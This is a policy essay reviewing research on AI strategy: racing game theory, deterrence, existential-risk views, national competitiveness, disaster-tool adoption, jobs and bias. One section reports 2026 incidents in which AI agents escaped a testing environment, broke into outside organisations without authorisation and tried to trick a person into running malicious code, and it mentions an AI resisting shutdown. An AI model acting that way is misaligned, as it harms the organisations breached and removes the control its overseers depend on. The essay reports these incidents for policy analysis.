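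Some invented numbers show how the incentives work. Let A be 10 and B be 2. Countries that make the same choice each have a 50 percent chance of winning, and a country that accelerates alone has an 80 percent chance. If the winner has accelerated, its AGI harms both countries, by either 2 or 6 points. One country's average score is then:

| Choices | Harm of 2 | Harm of 6 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Neither accelerates | 6.0 | 6.0 |
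| Only this country accelerates | 6.8 | 3.6 |
| Only the rival accelerates | 2.0 | −1.2 |
| Both accelerate | 4.0 | 0.0 |

With a harm of 2, accelerating is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both countries accelerate and score 4 when they could have scored 6. With a harm of 6, a country does better by holding back if it trusts its rival to do the same, but by accelerating if it expects the rival to accelerate. Abraham and colleagues likewise conclude that a greater perceived danger makes cooperation more stable but doesn't guarantee it. They expect the incentives to favour racing until countries share an understanding of the risks and have a way to coordinate.

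Root (2026) reaches a bleaker result in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In the basic game, cooperation between the United States and China produces the most growth, but the two countries end up sabotaging each other. Wonder weapons and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes make matters worse. Cooperation becomes possible once Root adds dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse and misalignment.

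The conclusions of these models depend on their assumptions. Abraham and colleagues assume that AGI will be a sudden break from existing AI, that exactly one country will develop it first, and that governments can control how fast their companies move. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects many small steps, with much faster progress in some fields than in others. If Mazarr is right, the benefit of developing AGI first is smaller and the case for racing is weaker.

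Mazarr's essay is a reply to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who propose that great powers deter one another by threatening to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. Mazarr doesn't find the threat credible, because neither side could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and neither could be sure when to strike. Mazarr wants both governments to promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and the United States to gather better intelligence, keep investing and make its society more resilient. Mazarr acknowledges a weakness in this position, which is that leaders who believe in a sudden breakthrough may act on that belief even if it is false.

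Predd has moved towards looking for common ground. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* that people can benefit from AI only if they keep meaningful control over their lives and rival powers remain stable enough to make that possible. Fudan University in Shanghai translated the paper for Chinese readers. In Fudan's introduction to the paper, Yuan (2026) highlights its claim that the United States and China both want to avoid losing their "capacity for self-determination". The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) reports that the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks.

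*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a strategy for avoiding disaster whichever path AI takes, rather than for winning the AI race or slowing it. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disable and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, so that a rival would gain little by attacking. The strategy is inspired by the Cold War, when nuclear forces that could survive a first strike made striking first pointless. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) adds a competitive reason for resilience, since a country that falls behind early could still pull ahead later.

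Rideout follows most naturally from Mitre and Predd's starting point, because it doesn't depend on knowing when AGI will come or who will build it. But rideout may be harder to separate from racing in practice than Frelinger and Mueller suggest. A country that has to counter a rival's rapidly improving AI weapons will want AI about as good as the rival's. Resilience against foreign attack also offers little protection against an American system that causes harm by itself.

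### What happened in 2026

In March 2025, Mitre testified that an AI could break out of its box. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) describes both incidents, summarising Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In July, Sella Nevo mentioned a model that had hacked a company on its own, probably referring to one of these incidents.

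According to *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026), the British government's AI Security Institute found that OpenAI and Anthropic agents took unauthorised actions during its tests, including an attempt to trick a person into running malicious code.

Of Mitre's five problems, AI acting on its own now has the strongest evidence. The incidents are much less serious than his extreme case, an AI that resists being turned off, but they show that agents can break into working organisations without being told to. Mazarr had also expected loss-of-control incidents to begin soon, perhaps within months, as part of a long series of separate dangers.

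The kind of skill in the million-programmer example did cause trouble. At the end of 2025, Negele and colleagues described agents that could restructure an entire codebase but couldn't reliably run a small vending-machine business. They explained that AI does best where data is plentiful and easy for machines to read, as in coding. By the following summer, the Commerce Department had restricted two models because of their hacking skills, and agents had broken into real organisations. Governments had to respond before settling whether any of these systems counted as AGI, which is a reason not to tie preparations to AGI's arrival. Negele and colleagues stopped collecting sources in November 2025, so their forecast of 2030 to 2040 doesn't account for this progress.

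Less evidence supports Mitre's more dramatic military fears. Hacking four organisations is far easier than disabling a major power's ability to retaliate, and the May talks between the American and Chinese leaders moved the two countries slightly away from confrontation.

The aftermath supports his complaint that governments know too little about technology they don't build. Bot Mutiny reports that the EU's AI Office found the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and asked for more information. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers the incidents. Formal investigations could open as early as December and could lead to fines of up to 3 percent of a company's yearly sales, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

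## The case for attending first to AI's effects on society

In early 2024, more than two years before AI agents broke into working organisations, five RAND researchers discussed on a panel whether AI is an existential risk. The term usually means a risk that threatens humanity's survival or could permanently ruin its prospects. RAND's 12 March newsletter, *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), printed what each speaker feared most. The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity’s Greatest Challenge Yet* also reports that two speakers answered yes, two answered no and one was unsure.

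### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

Benjamin Boudreaux, who studies the ethics of new technology, said yes, but he feared small harms that get worse over time, as with climate change, rather than a sudden event. He said AI might be a "slow-moving catastrophe" that weakens the institutions and personal agency people need to live meaningful lives. He thought this could be an existential loss even if nobody died, because people might stop doing meaningful things and lose their connection to one another.

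Jeff Alstott also said yes, but he worried about a sudden harm, that someone would bring back smallpox. He argued that lack of knowledge had been the main barrier to biological weapons, since the equipment is no longer hard to get, and that AI could supply the knowledge. RAND's own experiment had found no such help from 2023 models, but Alstott was talking about what AI might do in the future.

Jonathan Welburn did not think the threat from AI was irreversible. In his worst case, the owners of capital gradually end up with all the newest technology, the wealth and the power to decide. He said inequality was already high before AI arrived, and he worried that AI would add new forms of racial and gender bias. But he expected humanity to get through the shock eventually. Nidhi Kalra agreed that the threat was not irreversible. She called AI "gas on the fire" and was more concerned about the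 fires themselves, such as climate change, nuclear war and income inequality. She did worry, though, about a world where people can't tell fact from fiction.

Edward Geist was the undecided one. He called AI a potential "amplifier for human stupidity", because machines may do what people ask for instead of what they want, or repeat human mistakes faster and more often. He compared AI to nuclear weapons, saying that today's arsenals probably couldn't kill everyone, but that a determined country could plausibly build one that would.

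Boudreaux and Welburn both expected gradual harm but gave opposite answers. They disagreed partly over the word "existential", since the loss of meaning that Boudreaux described wouldn't count if the word covered only extinction. Another RAND scientist later took up the narrower question of extinction in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* and argued that it would be hard for AI to kill everyone. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that this conclusion is overconfident.

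The disagreement about speed has more practical consequences. Someone who fears a sudden attack will want to guard laboratories and models, while someone who fears gradual decline will look at schools, courts and employers. The two dangers may also be connected. The Debrief cites a hypothesis from Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher who wasn't on the panel, that gradual harms could weaken a society until one critical event causes an irreversible collapse. If so, Boudreaux's gradual catastrophe would make Alstott's sudden one more dangerous. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that the hypothesis needs more support. Boudreaux and Geist later helped write the common-ground paper by Predd and colleagues, which links the two concerns.

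### Mazarr's argument about national strength

In the Policy Lab *A New Age of Nations*, held on 18 February 2026, Michael Mazarr argues that success in the AI era depends as much on people, governance and opportunity as on technology. He explains the argument in more detail in a *Policy Minded* episode released on 25 June 2026. Many countries may get the technology, he says, but those whose societies can absorb it will prosper most over the following decades.

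Mazarr's main example is the Industrial Revolution. French scientists contributed as much as British ones to many of its innovations, but Britain became the leader. He credits a society that was friendlier to entrepreneurs, had more private capital to invest and had networks of engineers who experimented with new machines. Britain then spent 50 to 75 years on reforms to child labour, workers' rights, the environment and politics. He makes a similar point about the Cold War. Many people thought the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in basic science, but the more open and adaptable societies of the United States and its allies prevailed.

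The theory comes from a 15-month study for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which examines long-term military competition. In *The Sources of Societal Competitiveness*, Mazarr (2022) identifies seven qualities of successful nations. Such nations have ambition, a unified identity and opportunities open to people of every background. Their governments are active without being overbearing, their public and private institutions work, and their people are eager to learn and adapt. The nations also combine diversity with pluralism, in which several centres of authority overlap and compete.

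In the podcast, Mazarr explains how AI could help or harm ambition and opportunity. His other remarks and recommendations suggest similar possibilities for the remaining five qualities:

| Quality | How AI could strengthen it | How AI could drain it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambition and will | Visible successes create pride, as DeepSeek's did in China | People let AI think for them, or lose heart because they expect it to take their jobs |
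| Unified identity | Citizens who share the gains feel they have a common project | A sense of lost control deepens existing divisions |
| Shared opportunity | An ordinary person uses AI to argue a legal point against a local agency | AI replaces workers and makes it harder to move up |
| Active state | Officials who understand AI can guide its use | Government seems to be watching a process run out of control |
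| Effective institutions | AI and administrative reform together reduce bureaucracy | People feel even more powerless before a tax office or large company |
| Learning and adapting | Researchers and teachers use AI to test new methods | Students stop practising hard thinking, and bad information spreads |
| Diversity and pluralism | States, schools and firms try different approaches | A few people gain most of the power |

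Mazarr calls the habit of letting AI do one's thinking "cognitive offloading". It could leave a country with a powerful economy and army but a public that has lost its drive. He says the outcome depends on choices that Americans are barely discussing.

Mazarr is most worried about social division. The 2022 study rated American ambition, unity, opportunity and learning as at particular risk, so AI is arriving in a country that already has many problems. He compares the likely reaction to AI with the Brexit campaign's promise to "take back control". Many people find AI far more mysterious than a railway engine, and some students object to having to use it at all because of the electricity and water it consumes.

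### How well the history fits

The British example is weaker than Mazarr suggests. By his own account, the great reforms began in the 1830s, when Britain was already the leading industrial country, so they can't explain why it got ahead, though they may explain how it coped with industrialisation. Britain also had cheap coal, and France went through a revolution and two decades of war. The 2022 study accepts that geography, population and critical events affect national success, and describes its findings as the start of a debate.

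Britain's lead also faded. In later work from the same project, RAND describes Britain as far ahead of France in 1880 but unable to keep up in the second phase of industrialisation. Mazarr could answer that Britain had lost some of its social qualities by then. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to test. A historian who knows which country won can usually find ambition in its rise and complacency in its decline. A better test would measure the qualities of several rivals before anyone knew the result. The 2022 study didn't do this. It assessed the United States without ranking it against its competitors.

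China is the difficult case. In a 2024 newsletter, RAND says Beijing and Moscow have a narrower recipe for success, consisting of nationalism, central authority and willpower. Mazarr considers the American recipe more sustainable. Yet he says in the podcast that China's central government is moving faster than the United States to teach people about AI, although nobody knows how many of its directives schools carry out. If schools do follow them, central authority will have helped China learn and adapt, strengths Mazarr associates with open societies.

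Other RAND research supports his more modest claim that using AI well matters more than inventing it first. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* describes the competition as a marathon to spread AI through the economy, not a sprint to AGI. The Technology and Security Policy Center produced it, partly with philanthropic gifts, so this view also appears in RAND's donor-funded security work. Jackson's argument for resilience also supports putting use ahead of invention.

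### Reforming fast enough

Mazarr himself raises the objection that nineteenth-century Britain had decades to adjust, while societies may have less time to adjust to AI. In an industrial revolution, he says, a country might spend 10 to 40 years working out what schools should become, but with AI "we don't have that much time". He wants philanthropies, companies, and state and local governments to bring people together over the next couple of years and begin finding answers.

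He would start with education. For two to five years, schools and teachers would try different ways of using AI, guided by agreed principles such as widening opportunity and increasing students' agency. Researchers would collect the results, with AI's help, and policy would follow from what worked. This is more sensible than one national rule, because nobody yet knows what the rule should be. But AI models change within months, so a three-year trial might evaluate a tool that schools have stopped using by the time it ends. The experiments will be more useful if they study lasting questions, such as when students should work without AI, rather than compare particular products.

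Mazarr says the answer is "not about Washington, primarily", and that Britain's reforms came from popular activists, sympathetic aristocrats and prominent cultural figures. But in his study he names nineteenth-century Britain as a powerful example of an active state. His recommendations also rely heavily on government. According to RAND's newsletter of 5 February 2026, they include building AI expertise in the public sector, passing targeted laws to improve the information environment and cutting bureaucracy, all of which a grass-roots movement can demand but can't carry out by itself.

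The severity of the time problem depends on how fast AI changes daily life. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) explains that if AI resembles steam or electricity, institutions will adapt, though often slowly. If AI breaks the historical pattern, existing laws and methods of government could quickly become obsolete. In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) expect the effect on national power to take longer than some enthusiasts claim. That gives reformers more time to deal with schools and workplaces, but not with cyberattacks, which can do harm long before most offices have learned to use AI well.

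### Why useful tools go unused

The *Policy Minded* episode *Can AI Change How We Deal with Disasters?* (5 August 2026) has the most concrete evidence for Mazarr's view. Jessica Jensen and Glen Woodbury looked for AI products that could help with disasters. Jensen expected perhaps dozens, but the team found 1,179, so many that it had to use language models to collect information about them. People checked the results.

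Most of the products help during a disaster, for example by comparing satellite images from before and after a storm to find damaged buildings. Fewer help with recovery, and far fewer with preparation. The researchers found gaps in reuniting families, clearing debris and handling the dead. Many products also do only one narrow job, so an agency would have to buy several and connect them, which Jensen calls the "stacking problem".

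Emergency agencies also have more basic difficulties. Nearly all the products need a steady internet connection, which a disaster may cut. Most need technical staff, and many work only with another product that the agency must also buy. The research team could not find reliable prices. Jensen cites a 2025 study by Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre, which found that very few emergency managers had or used AI tools. She says anecdotal evidence suggests they have experimented much more since then.

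Here, technology is getting ahead of the institutions that could use it. Woodbury fears that large, well-funded agencies will adopt the tools while small ones fall behind. Jensen hopes AI will help agencies find the people whom disasters hurt most, including disabled people, but a poor county that can't afford the tools won't get that benefit. The remedies are fairly ordinary. Governments could change their purchasing rules and budgets, and companies could publish their prices and explain their products in plain language.

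The figure of 1,179 counts what companies sell and doesn't show which of it works in a flood. Woodbury says vendors' claims aren't enough and wants independent evaluations. The Markle Foundation commissioned the study for an initiative that helps organisations adopt AI, so the foundation had a reason to look for promising uses, but Jensen and Woodbury spend much of the episode on the obstacles.

RAND's recordings on homeland security deal with a government department that uses AI and also has to protect people from it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Homeland Security*, Price, Yeung and Kotila (2024) discuss how machine learning might help the department's agencies and what risks it poses to their work. A Policy Lab that RAND (2025) posted in February also covers what the public thinks of these uses. Public opinion matters more here than it does for most products, because travellers who dislike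 a border agency's AI can't choose a different agency. If people think such systems are unfair, they could come to distrust government, as Mazarr fears.

### Jobs

Welburn's worry about wealth and Mazarr's about opportunity both depend partly on how AI affects work. In *AI and the Future of Work*, Sytsma, Zaber and Slama (2024) ask whether AI will be a fifth industrial revolution and which jobs it will replace, reshape or expand. The webinar took place on 11 December 2024, and RAND posted the recording a week later.

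Tobias Sytsma had studied the question with Sousa in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Force* (2023). They used language-processing software to compare the tasks in each occupation with the text of American technology patents. They counted an occupation as exposed to AI if AI patents closely matched its tasks. Nearly all American occupations were exposed to some degree, and the relationship between exposure and job growth depended on how routine the tasks were.

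Exposure does not necessarily lead to unemployment, though it is easily misread that way. A patent may describe a tool that helps a worker, replaces one or never reaches the market. If nearly every occupation is exposed, accountants and nurses can learn very little about their prospects from exposure alone.

Researchers now have records of how people use AI. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) combine an older forecast of which jobs computers could take over with scores based on the use of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and compare both with jobs and wages from 2019 to 2024. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* also draws on observed use to sort occupations into four groups. The bureau still calls AI's possible effects on employment "highly uncertain".

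Employment figures from 2026 give some reason to worry about young workers. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers. The Banque de France reports in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, though total headcount shows no discernible fall. But Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Head Topics adds in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026) that youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something else must explain at least part of the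 decline.

The French figures suggest that employers may be hiring fewer beginners while keeping their current staff. None of this amounts to the mass replacement of workers, but a drop in junior hiring would still damage shared opportunity, because people usually learn a profession in a junior job. The problem might not show up in total employment figures for years.

### Bias and liability

AI can also affect who gets a job. *How AI Exacerbates Bias and Inequity* (Boudreaux, Crosby and colleagues, 2024), a Policy Lab posted on 26 November, explains how training data and algorithms interact to produce unfair outcomes for vulnerable communities, and what people can do about it.

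Suppose a company's managers rejected most applicants from one poor district, and the company trains a program on those decisions. The program will learn to give applicants from that district low scores. Deleting race from the records may not help, because an address can reveal much of the same information. If the company trains the next version on the people the program selected, the prejudice can become stronger.

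The word "exacerbates" implies a comparison, however. A biased program may still be fairer than the managers it replaces, and an auditor can test it with thousands of invented applications, more than any manager would have time to read. But a popular program can repeat the same mistake at hundreds of companies, far beyond the one office that a prejudiced manager affects.

People harmed by AI may try to recover their losses under tort law, which lets injured people sue those responsible. RAND's *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* announced an invitation-only panel on the subject for 24 October 2024. The speakers included a lawyer for consumers, an insurance industry executive and the head of a nonprofit that works to reduce harm from AI. Under the same title, RAND (2025) published a written summary of a panel discussion the following September. It lists six tools:

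- proactive governance;
- rules for particular sectors;
- sandboxes, usually supervised trials under relaxed rules;
- safe harbours, which typically protect companies from liability if they meet set standards;
- the courts;
- shared responsibility.

Some of these tools work against each other. A safe harbour encourages companies to follow a standard, but if the standard is weak, an injured person may be unable to sue and the company has little reason to do better. Lawsuits also work better for some harms than others. A rejected applicant might be able to prove that a hiring program discriminated, but it would be hard to sue over the slow loss of agency that Boudreaux described in 2024, because it has no single victim, date or culprit.
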